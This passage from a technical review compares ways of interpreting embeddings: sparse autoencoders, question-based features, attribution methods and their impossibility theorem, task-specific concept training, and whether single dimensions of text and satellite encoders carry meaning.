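The answers work much better for sentence similarity than for search. At the fourth level, they reach 92 per cent of AnglE's score for sentence similarity but only 56 per cent for search, even though the small models start from the same kind of embedding. Some of this loss comes from rounding every probability to 0 or 1. The rest suggests that the encoder represents distinctions that almost 14,000 questions do not capture.

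The questions are biased towards properties that a language model can detect. The model generates them from a few texts in each cluster, so a property that varies within clusters but not between them may never get a question. It also provides the answers used for training. An auditor who wants to know whether the company's embeddings reveal a customer's native language can add that question, which is an advantage over a sparse autoencoder, which may not learn a suitable feature. But if the language model can't identify the native language from a short message, the training answers will be poor and so will the small model's predictions. The embedding could still contain traces that a probe trained on customers' actual native languages would find.

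A sparse autoencoder doesn't depend on the language model until the naming stage, because its features come from the embeddings themselves. The size of its reconstruction error is also known, even if the content of that error isn't. The question method has no equivalent measure, because the answers don't add up to the embedding. None of these studies compares the two methods on the same encoder, so it is unclear which loses more information for a given number of features or questions.

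They also differ in what they can explain. If the company already has a linear fraud head, it can use sparse features to break down the head's score into named contributions and an error term. It can't do this with a list of answers, because it would have to train a new fraud head on them. The company could read the new head's weights directly, but they would explain only that head's decisions, not those of the head already in use.

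## Fourth view: explain only once the task is known

Even when the entries are readable, a dictionary of features or a list of questions usually has thousands of them, and the company's routing head may depend on only a dozen. Researchers who prefer to wait for the task would explain only that dozen.

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to text classifiers. They point out that later layers can discard directions that don't matter to the decision, so an explanation needn't account for everything in a hidden state. They rebuild the hidden state from their concepts and count how often the classifier's decision stays the same, rather than measuring reconstruction error. By this standard, an explanation for the toy head (0, 0, 1) could get the first two dimensions completely wrong without lowering its score.

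A nonlinear head can ignore even more. Suppose a fraud head outputs max(0, h₃ − 1). It outputs 0 for "late refund", whose embedding is (2, −1, 0.5), and also for (20, 40, 0.9), which is almost at a right angle to it. The embeddings (2, −1, 1) and (2, −1, 1.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the head outputs 0 for one and 0.5 for the other. An explanation based on similarity would describe the first pair as very different and the second as nearly identical, although the head distinguishes only the second pair.

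The other argument is that people affected by a decision need to know the reasons for it. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* that institutions use AI text detectors to flag student essays and screen job applications, often without being able to inspect the result. A student accused of submitting AI-written work needs to know what in the essay led to the accusation. A full description of the embedding, including the essay's subject and tone, wouldn't give the student grounds for an appeal.

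### An impossibility theorem for attribution

A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would improve their chance of approval. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions from Integrated Gradients or SHAP can't reliably answer such questions about how changing one input value would change the output.

The problem is easiest to see in a model with a single input x, where completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at x minus the output at the baseline. Suppose one model is f(x) = x, and another, g, rises with slope 2 until x = 1.5 and then falls with slope −2. Both output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 2 at x = 2, so both attributions at x = 2 are 2, even though raising x slightly from there increases f and decreases g.

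Linearity extends the argument to many input values. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, for a model of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … , it gives each value the same attribution as it would if that value's function were the whole model. This differs slightly from the linearity that the stored table of attributions relies on, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the input value can vary continuously around its present level, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with linear pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

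Suppose a user applies some rule to the attributions to decide whether the output rises or falls near the input. Let specificity be the rule's probability of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity its probability of recognising a falling one, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a rule recognises every rising model at least 90 per cent of the time, there are falling models that it recognises no more than 10 per cent of the time. A coin flip does as well by this measure, since its two rates also add up to 100 per cent. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that increasing the value will increase the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the value has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers made the second inference, treating eligibility rules with Shapley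 values near zero as irrelevant to survival.

This is a worst-case result, and it might not apply to trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore considered the simple models axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1 and with a suitable baseline, the attribution had the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image collections. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test of whether a value mattered or which way to change it. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, which is a smaller unit than most users would ask about.

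Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the end use and then test the model directly. For example, a hospital may want to know whether an X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark covering ten pixels. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a reaction of more than 1 per cent with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms.

### Which explanations the theorem affects

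The stored table exactly reproduces the attribution that Integrated Gradients would give for a later linear head, so it is just as unreliable. The theorem's exception for linear models doesn't apply here because the embedding isn't linear in the input, even though the head is linear in the embedding. Label-free importance and COCOA have the same problem if the analyst computes them with Integrated Gradients or SHAP. RELAX and TAGE don't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't establish whether they are reliable.

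The theorem needs values that can vary by degree, but a word is either in the message or not. The theorem therefore covers the numbers that represent each word inside a text encoder, but not directly whether deleting the word would change the score. Attribution can still mislead about deletion. In the earlier min(x₁, x₂) example, Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to x₂, although setting x₂ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

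Sparse features do better, as long as the question is about the features themselves. Adding one unit of feature i's direction dᵢ to the embedding changes the score of a linear head with weights w by exactly w·dᵢ, because this step doesn't involve the encoder. The difficulty returns when we trace the feature back to the words that activated it, because we then have to go through the encoder.

The theorem still applies once the task is known, because Integrated Gradients is just as complete and linear when applied directly to the routing head's score. But the task provides a question with a checkable answer. The company can delete "twice", run the message again and see whether it still goes to billing. Without a routing head, an analyst can measure how far the deletion moves the embedding, but can't tell whether that would change a decision.

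### Fitting sparse features to a task or a list of concepts

The simplest way to use the task is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on a finished classifier. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that does this for a news classifier and shows users how the features relate to the predictions. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, with eight active at a time.

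ClassifSAE, the method of Le Bail and colleagues, also uses the classifier's decisions to shape the features. It trains a sparse autoencoder together with a small second classifier, which sees only a reserved group of features and has to reproduce the original decisions. The total loss is

L = λ₁·L_SAE + λ₂·L_class + λ₃·L_sparse.

The first term is the usual reconstruction loss. The second penalises the small classifier's errors, which pushes concepts relevant to the task into the reserved group. The third penalises any feature active on more than a set share of the sentences, here 10 per cent.

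Le Bail and colleagues tested it on seven language models and four classification tasks, including news topics and film reviews, with 20 concepts per method. HI-Concept, an earlier method, trains its concepts to have a large effect on the prediction. Coherence is the average similarity between sentences that activate the same concept, scaled so that an average pair of sentences scores zero. The figures below are averages over the seven models.

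| Method | Decisions preserved | Decisions changed by removing an active concept | Coherence | Sentences activating a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |

Knowing the task roughly doubled both the effect of the concepts and their coherence. The gain in effect was large for the smaller models, but on Mistral 7B the plain autoencoder did slightly better (11.6 against 11.3 per cent). The coherence score is computed with another encoder, Sentence-BERT, so concepts score higher when they match that encoder's measure of similarity. Le Bail and colleagues also trained the plain autoencoder on the same task's sentences rather than as a broad, task-free dictionary, so the comparison measures only the part of the benefit of waiting for the task that comes from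 using the classifier's decisions.

Guided SAE starts from a list of concepts instead of a head. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, reserve one feature for each concept and train it to be near 1 when the concept is present and near 0 when it's absent, while the other features help with reconstruction. They used activations from Llama 3 8B and 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as phone numbers. They scored how well each concept had a feature to itself:

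score = A × (local + global) / 2.

A is the accuracy of the best single feature. "Local" is twice the accuracy lost when that feature is unavailable, and "global" is 1 minus the average accuracy gained by adding more features. For a plain autoencoder, the averages give a score of 0.70 × (0.02 + 0.76)/2 = 0.27. The guided version scored 0.52. Its best feature was 86 per cent accurate, and the plain autoencoder needed 41 features on average to match that.

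Each reserved feature is in effect a probe trained alongside the autoencoder, so it should outperform features learned without labels. The plain autoencoder's low "local" value is more informative. Removing its best feature for a concept barely reduced accuracy, so other features carried the same information. An auditor could use the guided method to reserve a position for a customer's native language before any head exists, but would need labelled messages. Härle and colleagues acknowledge that labelling becomes impractical for many concepts.

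El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, fix the whole list in advance. Each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", gets a block of ten numbers. The block is zero if the concept is absent from a text and has the same learned values in every text that contains it. Training adjusts these values and a linear decoder to reproduce the embeddings:

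L = ‖X − W·σ(Y)‖.

X holds the embeddings, Y holds the concept blocks, W holds the decoder's weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. El Harzli and colleagues trained this model in 12 minutes on embeddings of about 1,500 image prompts, taken from the frozen text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They swapped the blocks for dark and blond hair in combinations that the training prompts didn't include. The hair colour changed correctly in every image they inspected, more than 50 in total, but they warn that this may be an easy case and that edits sometimes altered other parts of the picture.

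The method is better suited to editing than to explaining new inputs. Its basic version cannot compute the blocks from an embedding, and the optional encoder still needs a mask that specifies which concepts are present. Someone would have to list the concepts in a customer's message before the method could describe the message's embedding.

### Do task-free features make better probes?

If sparse features correspond to the concepts that later tasks need, a probe on a few of them should work well, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes/no datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or logical entailment. They passed the last-token activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B through published sparse autoencoders. For each dataset, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose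 averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the original activations.

For each of 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data, first excluding sparse probes and then including them. Sparse probes were chosen on 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score, and didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced. Plain logistic regression did better than sparse probes when some training labels were wrong, and usually also when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an area under the curve of 0.99 in English texts, but only 0.64 in French ones.

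Their attempt to explain an earlier favourable result shows how much the baseline matters. Sparse probes on the last token beat the baselines on only 2.2 per cent of datasets. Taking each feature's highest value over all tokens raised this to 19.6 per cent, but the baselines were still limited to the last token. When the baselines could also use all tokens, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

Other experiments found similar results. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), plain logistic probes reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. The benchmark uses artificial activations with known features, so wrong labels can't explain the gap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also found no advantage in giving the same probe sparse features instead of the original activations. Sparse codes did help when a slower algorithm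 computed them separately for each input from the true dictionary, which suggests that the problem is how autoencoders learn and compute the codes, not sparsity itself.

These experiments used language models or artificial data. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied frozen AlphaEarth embeddings in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, but compared single features with single dimensions instead of fitting probes. For each group of land-cover concepts, such as water or cropland, they selected the most specific feature and the most specific dimension. The features responded only to their own group, but the dimensions detected the group better, with an average area under the curve of 0.84, against 0.75 for the features. A sparse autoencoder with a random, untrained dictionary produced features about as specific as the trained ones, so the trained features' specificity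 comes mostly from being inactive on most pixels.

Dugan and colleagues got a more favourable result. They kept only features whose names predicted their activity well and fitted a logistic regression to detect AI-written text. The table gives the area under the curve, as a percentage, on texts like the training texts and on a test set from different sources.

| Detector | Similar texts | Different texts |
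|---|---|---|
| Neural detector, fine-tuned for the task | 99.8 | 85.6 |
| Sparse features of the fine-tuned detector | 99.2 | 82.4 |
| Sparse features of the original model | 95.2 | 88.2 |
| The same, with the autoencoder adapted to the task's texts | 96.9 | 95.3 |

On different texts, features of the original model beat the specialised detector. But the main comparison doesn't include a plain probe on the original model's activations, so the advantage may come from leaving the model unchanged rather than from the sparse features. The four detectors are separate classifiers, so if a school used the neural detector to accuse a student, the sparse features of the original model wouldn't explain the accusation.

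The probe results are a reason not to replace the original vectors with sparse features when accuracy matters. They are a weaker objection to using the features to describe a linear head, because the head still runs on the original embedding and keeps its accuracy.

### What waiting gives up

Auditors and encoder makers often have no task to wait for. A company with hundreds of heads can wait for each task, but explaining each head separately takes time, mainly people's time. ClassifSAE took about 14 minutes to train on the largest model tested, so training it for a hundred heads would take about a day on one graphics processor. At 20 concepts per head, somebody would then have to name and check 2,000 concepts, and every new head would add more. Fitting an explainer to each task doesn't guarantee a better explanation, since TAGE had higher average fidelity than explainers trained on the task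 itself.

An explanation fitted to one task can also miss what a later head uses. A company that explains its routing head through refunds, delays and login trouble may have no concept for the odd phrasing that a fraud head later uses. If the encoder is frozen, the embedding is unchanged and the company only has to repeat the explanation. Fine-tuning the encoder for one task is riskier. In the experiment by Dugan and colleagues, features from the fine-tuned model did best on familiar texts and worst on unfamiliar ones.

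The table compares the approaches for a company that keeps adding heads to one frozen encoder.

| Approach | Work before the first task | Work for each new head | What the reader gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute each dimension | One backward pass per dimension and input | A weighted sum, if the head is linear | A score for each input part | Dimensions remain unnamed |
| Explain the whole embedding | Choosing a similarity or examples | None | The input parts that shape the embedding | May credit parts that the head ignores |
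| Sparse features | Training and naming a dictionary | Multiplying feature strengths by the head's weights on them, if the head is linear | Named contributions and an error term | Names can be wrong, and the error has none |
| Yes/no questions | Writing and answering thousands of questions | Training a new head on the answers | A head with readable inputs | Doesn't explain existing heads |
| Wait for the task | None | A new explanation, sometimes with labels and training | Reasons for one head's decisions | Nothing to offer before the head exists |

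## Do single dimensions have meanings of their own?

Unless something in the training favours one set of axes over another, any meaning a single dimension appears to have is accidental. An analyst could sort the company's stored messages by dimension 812, see that most of the top ones complain about late deliveries, and name the dimension "lateness", but a different encoder could support exactly the same searches and predictions without any such dimension.

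### Rotating the embedding and the heads together

Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix. Replace every embedding h with Rh and the weights w of every linear head with Rw. Each score then becomes

(Rw)·(Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh = w·h,

which is what it was before. A head with a hidden layer can absorb the rotation too, because its first step consists of such weighted sums.

Suppose a toy image encoder has one dimension for dogs and one for indoor scenes. Rotating the embedding by 45 degrees moves "dog" from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and "indoors" from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71). The weights of a head that detects dogs change from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71).

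| Photo | Original embedding | Rotated embedding | Dog score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| Empty room | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 |
| Dog on a sofa | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1 |
| Empty beach | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first dimension is now 0.71 × (dog − indoors) and the second is 0.71 × (dog + indoors). The head still detects every dog, but sorting photos by the first dimension would only confuse the analyst, because a photo of a dog on a sofa has the same value as a photo of an empty beach.

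Training may not distinguish the two encoders either. Contrastive losses such as InfoNCE compare embeddings through dot products, and (Rh)·(Rh′) = h·h′. Lengths, distances and cosine similarities also stay the same. If the encoder's last layer computes h = Vu + c, an encoder with RV and Rc in place of V and c has the same loss. There are infinitely many such encoders, and the loss does not favor the one with a dimension for dogs.

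Good results on downstream tasks are therefore no evidence that single dimensions mean anything. An attribution for one dimension can still be calculated correctly. In the rotated encoder, the first dimension's map would give the dog's pixels positive scores and the sofa's pixels negative ones. But the map explains a mixture that nobody would have chosen to study. TAGE's one-hot explanations have the same weakness, while rotation-invariant scores such as label-free importance do not. The rotated embedding also still has directions for "dog" and "indoors", although they no longer line up with the axes.

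### What can tie meaning to the axes

The argument fails wherever a step treats each dimension separately. For example, the activation function ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It leaves "indoors" at (0, 1) but turns the rotated version, (−0.71, 0.71), into (0, 0.71). Rotating the input to a ReLU therefore changes what the network computes. But if the encoder applies such functions only in its earlier layers, a final linear layer can mix their outputs again.

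The optimiser can also favour certain axes. Adam, a common choice, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's gradient. On the first step, this makes all the changes equally large, so only the signs of the gradient matter. Suppose the gradient for the last layer's two constants, c, is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent changes them in proportion to (3, 1) and makes the equivalent change in the rotated encoder. Adam changes them in proportion to (1, 1). In the rotated encoder, the gradient is (1.41, 2.83) and Adam again uses (1, 1), which corresponds to (1.41, 0) on the original axes. Training can therefore make two equivalent encoders different, but nothing in this calculation makes the favoured axes line up with concepts.

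Sparsity penalties come closer to doing that. A penalty equal to the sum of absolute values is 1 for a dog on a beach with the original axes and 1.41 with the rotated ones. For a dog on a sofa, it is 2 with the original axes and 1.41 with the rotated ones. If more than about 41 per cent of the photos that show a dog or a room show both, the rotated axes have the lower total penalty. The penalty favours axes that give short descriptions of common inputs, and these axes need not match the concepts a person would list.

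Nested (Matryoshka) training teaches an encoder to produce embeddings that still work when cut to, for example, their first 64 or 128 dimensions. This makes early dimensions more important than late ones. But the first 64 can still rotate among themselves without changing any dot product in the loss, so no single one of them needs a meaning. The ordering may not matter much in practice either. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, compared versions of the text encoder MPNet with and without nested training and found that shortening the embeddings affected both about equally. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

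Analysts can test whether an encoder's axes are more meaningful than other directions by rotating its embeddings at random and repeating the analysis. If they can name the rotated dimensions just as easily, the names they gave the original dimensions are little evidence that the encoder's axes are more meaningful. Many published results on single dimensions are hard to interpret without this comparison.

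### Looking for better axes

If the encoder's original dimensions are mixtures, an analyst can search for other axes with independent component analysis. The method first rescales the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Any rotation of the rescaled embeddings keeps these properties, so the method then picks the rotation whose components are least normally distributed. It does this because a mixture of independent quantities is usually closer to a normal distribution than the quantities themselves.

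One measure of this is excess kurtosis, κ, which is zero for a normal distribution and high for a quantity that is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. For independent components s₁ and s₂ with equal variance, and weights whose squares add up to one,

κ(a₁s₁ + a₂s₂) = a₁⁴·κ(s₁) + a₂⁴·κ(s₂).

If a tenth of the photos contain a dog and, independently, a tenth were taken indoors, each original dimension has an excess kurtosis of 5.1. After the 45-degree rotation, both weights are 0.71 in size and their fourth powers are 0.25, so each new dimension has an excess kurtosis of 0.25 × 5.1 + 0.25 × 5.1 = 2.6. Searching for the directions with the highest excess kurtosis therefore recovers the dog and indoor axes, but not their order or signs. If an encoder's own axes were already the independent ones, the method would return almost the same axes, perhaps in a different order, so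 it is a useful way to check them.

The method assumes that components are independent, but the things they represent may not be. Dogs and homes, for example, often appear in the same photographs. The method also finds at most as many components as there are dimensions, so it couldn't separate three topics that share two dimensions, though a sparse autoencoder might. Finally, a component can have an unusual distribution without having a readable meaning. One that responds only to a rare formatting error, for example, would have a very high kurtosis.

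### Training dimensions to be separate

Developers can also train an encoder to prefer certain axes. A variational autoencoder gives each dimension a mean and its own amount of random noise, and the decoder has to rebuild the input from the noisy values. Since the noise is separate for each dimension, rotating the embedding changes the objective. Two variants, the β-VAE and the TC-VAE, add pressure, controlled by a setting called β, for the dimensions to be disentangled, so that each responds to one factor in the data, such as the size of an object.

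Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether attribution would reveal these factors. They trained 120 such models with three dimensions each on MNIST digits, and another 120 with six dimensions each on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes. For every dimension they mapped the pixels that mattered, then correlated the maps of different dimensions. If disentangled dimensions relied on different pixels, the maps should have become less alike as β rose. The rank correlation between β and the similarity of the maps was −0.15 on MNIST, a slight effect in the expected direction, but +0.43 on dSprites, where the maps became more alike.

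Single maps were also hard to read. In one dSprites model, a dimension responded to the inside of one square but only to the edges of a similar square. Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the overlap by saying that different factors can depend on the same pixels. For example, a shape's edges show both its position and its size.

They go too far in concluding that adding up the maps of all dimensions, as label-free importance does, loses no interpretable information about individual dimensions. If one dimension tracks position and another tracks size, both maps may show the edges, but sorting images by each dimension would still reveal the difference. The experiment is evidence against naming dimensions from attribution maps, but it isn't evidence that the dimensions lack meanings. It also uses β as its measure of disentanglement, so a model with a high β would count as strongly disentangled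 even if it failed to separate the factors.

### Outlier dimensions

Some ordinary language models have axes that clearly differ from arbitrary directions. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, define an outlier dimension as one with at least five times the average variance. The largest outlier variance was about 3,512 in GPT-2 and 4.9 in BERT. A random rotation would spread the variance of GPT-2's largest outlier over all 768 dimensions, adding about 4.6 to each on average, so randomly chosen axes would almost never include one with such high variance.

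Earlier research, which Rudman and colleagues cite, traces outlier dimensions to word frequency, because common words have much larger values in them than rare words do. Word frequency can explain why one direction dominates, but not why that direction lines up with an axis. That happens only if some part of the model or its training treats dimensions separately, as the Adam optimizer does. A dimension that mainly reflects word frequency is of little use to an analyst looking for topics.

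Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on five yes/no tasks, such as recognising positive film reviews. They replaced each classifier with a threshold on the single dimension with the highest variance. In GPT-2 this lowered accuracy by only 2.9 per cent on average, and on the film reviews it made almost no difference (91.7 against 91.8 per cent). In BERT the average loss was 16.3 per cent. But the most variable dimension wasn't always the most useful. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, BERT's accuracy fell by 22.7 per cent with its most variable dimension and only 0.6 per cent with its fifth most variable.

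These models were fine-tuned on each task. The same few dimensions in GPT-2 remained outliers whatever the task, so fine-tuning seems to have stored each task's answer in dimensions that already had high variance. One dimension could carry sentiment after one round of fine-tuning and something else after another, so naming it from the original model, without a task, would not have revealed either use.

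Takeshita and colleagues tested outliers in six finished text encoders, which is closer to the company's situation. They looked for dimensions with extreme values in the average embedding, rather than high variance, and found between 1 and 32 per encoder. In five encoders, removing these outliers affected search no more than removing the same number of other dimensions. In the sixth, E5-Mistral, the search score was 0.651 after removing all 32 outliers and 0.626 after removing 32 other dimensions. Perhaps the outliers had similar large values for every text, which would make all texts look more alike. In these encoders, an extreme average value is a poor guide to which dimensions are worth explaining.

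### A dozen dimensions for one property of language

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, make the best case for meaningful dimensions in text encoders. They had a language model write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of several properties, such as tense ("The river flows swiftly" and "The river flowed swiftly"). They averaged BERT's token vectors into one embedding per sentence and scored every dimension on three tests:

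- whether its value shifted consistently within the pairs (60 per cent of the score)
- how much its value revealed about which sentence of the pair it came from (20 per cent)
- how much weight it received in a classifier after the weakest dimensions had dropped out (20 per cent).

Then they trained classifiers on the highest-scoring dimensions, adding one dimension at a time until accuracy reached 95 per cent of what all 768 achieved. For most properties this took fewer than 12 dimensions. Factuality, the difference between "The car is red" and "The car could be red", took four. The results for GPT-2 and MPNet were similar.

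A score of 1.0 means that a dimension came first on all three tests, but it may still capture only part of the property. Dimension 180 scored 1.0 for definiteness, the difference between "the bird" and "a bird", yet the classifier needed 25 dimensions to reach the target. The selected dimensions also carried information about other properties. Those selected for emphasis, as in "surprisingly easy", predicted definiteness with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.5 per cent for the full embedding.

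Small subsets of informative dimensions can also arise when no axis is special. If a 768-dimensional embedding is rotated at random, twelve dimensions hold on average 1.6 per cent of the squared length of a direction that separates negated sentences from the rest. The best twelve hold about 12 per cent, because some dimensions happen to lie closer to that direction than others. That could be enough for an accurate classifier when the signal is strong and the sentences are short and artificial. Repeating the experiment on randomly rotated embeddings would show whether BERT's original axes do better than random ones.

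### Removing half of the dimensions

If each dimension had a unique meaning, deleting a random half of them would remove half of the meanings, and scores on some tasks would fall sharply. Takeshita and colleagues tried this with their six encoders on 14 search tasks and 12 classification tasks. The table gives the percentage of the original score that remained, averaged over ten random halves. The search figure for E5-Mistral comes from a smaller version of the benchmark.

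| Encoder | Search | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7 | 96.6 |
| Contriever | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| E5-large | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6 | 97.4 |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9 | 97.8 |

Removing a random half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10 per cent in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception was Contriever, which lost 12.7 per cent on search, although the paper's summary says every loss was under 10 per cent. Results varied little between the random selections, so it hardly mattered which half was removed.

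This is roughly what the rotation argument would predict. If an embedding has d dimensions with no special axes, keeping m of them typically changes a cosine similarity c by about

(1 − c²)·√(1/m − 1/d).

Keeping half of 1,024 dimensions changes a similarity of 0.5 by about 0.02, which is too small to alter most rankings.

Takeshita and colleagues looked for a different explanation. They first ruled out redundancy. As they trained an encoder, its dimensions became less correlated, yet half-size embeddings kept about the same share of the full score throughout. The formula fits that observation because it doesn't require correlated dimensions. They then removed one dimension at a time and found many "degrading" dimensions, whose removal raised the score. There were 430 out of 1,024 for E5-large on classification and 498 out of 768 for Contriever on search. They think removing a random half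 does little harm because it takes away helpful and harmful dimensions together.

However, removing one dimension from E5-large barely changed the average classification score, which stayed between about 0.7140 and 0.7146. Removing one dimension after a random rotation would probably also cause small changes in both directions. Removing only the degrading dimensions did improve Sentence-T5's search results, but the researchers appear to have selected the dimensions and measured the improvement on the same datasets.

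They also report that tasks share degrading dimensions, with more than 20 per cent of MPNet's dimensions lowering the score on five of 13 search datasets. Chance could produce that figure. If every dimension independently had a 40 per cent probability of lowering the score on each dataset, 22 per cent would do so on exactly five. No dimension lowered the score on all 13. Harmfulness is therefore hardly a fixed property that an analyst could include in a dimension's description.

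How many dimensions an encoder can lose depends on the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, studied encoders that receive an instruction along with the text. They kept only the first dimensions of each embedding and confirmed that choosing dimensions at random gave similar results. With 2 of its 3,584 dimensions, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 on classification, slightly more than E5-large did with all 1,024 (75.7). With 512 dimensions, its search score dropped by about 1.5 points, and it kept falling as more were removed.

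Their explanation is that a classification instruction confines the embeddings to fewer directions. For gte-Qwen2, they estimated an intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which nearby embeddings really differ) of 22 with classification instructions and 32 to 36 with search instructions. If almost any two dimensions are enough to tell positive reviews from negative ones, many dimensions must reflect sentiment. Naming one of them "sentiment" would be correct but wrongly suggest that the others reflect something else.

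Some tasks need nearly all of the dimensions. When Takeshita and colleagues deleted half the dimensions of the last internal vector of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the model kept 97 per cent of its score on a reading test, but its accuracy on mathematical word problems fell from 76 per cent to about 1 per cent.

### AlphaEarth's 64 numbers

Satellite embeddings allow a more direct test because researchers can compare each dimension with physical measurements of the same place. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* reports that, in Morocco, dimension A30 was the best single match for one short-wave infrared band, with a rank correlation of 0.60. But a linear probe on all 64 dimensions reached an R² of 0.93.

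These two numbers are on different scales. Rank correlation measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another, whereas R² is the share of variance that a prediction explains. If 0.60 were an ordinary correlation, a straight-line prediction from A30 alone would have an R² of 0.36. That conversion is only approximate for a rank correlation, but the gap between 0.36 and 0.93 is too large to come from the difference in measures, so most of the information about the band lies in combinations of dimensions.

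One entry in the same results is almost certainly a misprint that makes it look like the opposite case. For average greenness measured by the Sentinel-2 satellite, the paper's table lists a correlation of 0.77 with A49 but an R² of only 0.20 for the full probe. A probe that can use A49 should explain far more than that, at least if the relationship is roughly linear. The paper's text gives an R² of 0.90, and the same index from the Landsat satellites has 0.91. The correlation may be wrong too, because the text and the abstract give 0.72.

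Some information may be missing from the embedding or hard to extract from it. The probes recovered 36-month averages of measurements well, with a median R² of about 0.90, but the median was only 0.20 for the month in which a measurement peaked. This was a hard test because the peak could fall in any of three years, and an AlphaEarth embedding summarises only one. If the embedding lacks information about timing, naming its dimensions would not help a user whose task depends on when a crop ripens.

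Benavides-Martínez, Guthrie and colleagues (2026), in *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?*, tried to assign dimensions to types of land cover. They ran more than 130,000 experiments, each in a randomly chosen region, in which a classifier had to distinguish one type, such as water or cropland, from all others. They ranked the dimensions by importance and found the smallest set of top-ranked dimensions that gave the classifier 98 per cent of its full performance. This set had two dimensions for water, four for mangroves and twelve for shrubland. They call a dimension a "specialist" if it is in the set for only one land cover and a "generalist" if it is in the sets for several. They conclude that the embedding is organised hierarchically.

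The counts alone don't support a hierarchy. The table compares them with the counts expected if each land cover's set were chosen at random from the 64 dimensions, with its size unchanged.

| Land covers a dimension belongs to | Dimensions found | Expected from random draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16 |
| One | 20 | 24 |
| Two | 11 | 16 |
| Three | 9 | 6 |
| Four or more | 3 | 2 |

The match is close enough that random draws could plausibly have produced the same mix of specialists and generalists. The reasons given for the shared dimensions are also easy to invent afterwards. For example, Benavides-Martínez and colleagues label a dimension shared by mangroves and moss or lichen "Extreme conditions".

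The links between particular dimensions and land covers are better supported, but they are loose. The water specialist ranked among the two most important dimensions in 14 per cent of the water experiments, well above the 3 per cent expected by chance, but in the rest the top two were other dimensions. "Water needs two dimensions" therefore seems to mean that two are enough in each region, though which two varies. The paper still suggests that users could store only the dimensions they need. Another dimension, A02, ranked in the top two in about a tenth of the experiments for both water and built-up land, but it counts as uninterpreted because it wasn't in the minimum sets.

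All four kinds of classifier were built from decision trees, which split the data on one dimension at a time. Unlike linear heads, they are sensitive to rotation of the embedding, so a dimension's importance partly depends on how well the axes suit these splits.

The studies also number the dimensions differently. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues count from A01 to A64, while Google and the other two AlphaEarth papers count from A00 to A63, so the same label may refer to neighbouring dimensions. Under either numbering, A30 and A38, which tracked infrared light and moisture in Morocco, are in no land cover's minimum set. So a dimension can closely track a physical quantity and still not be needed for a task that one would expect to depend on that quantity.

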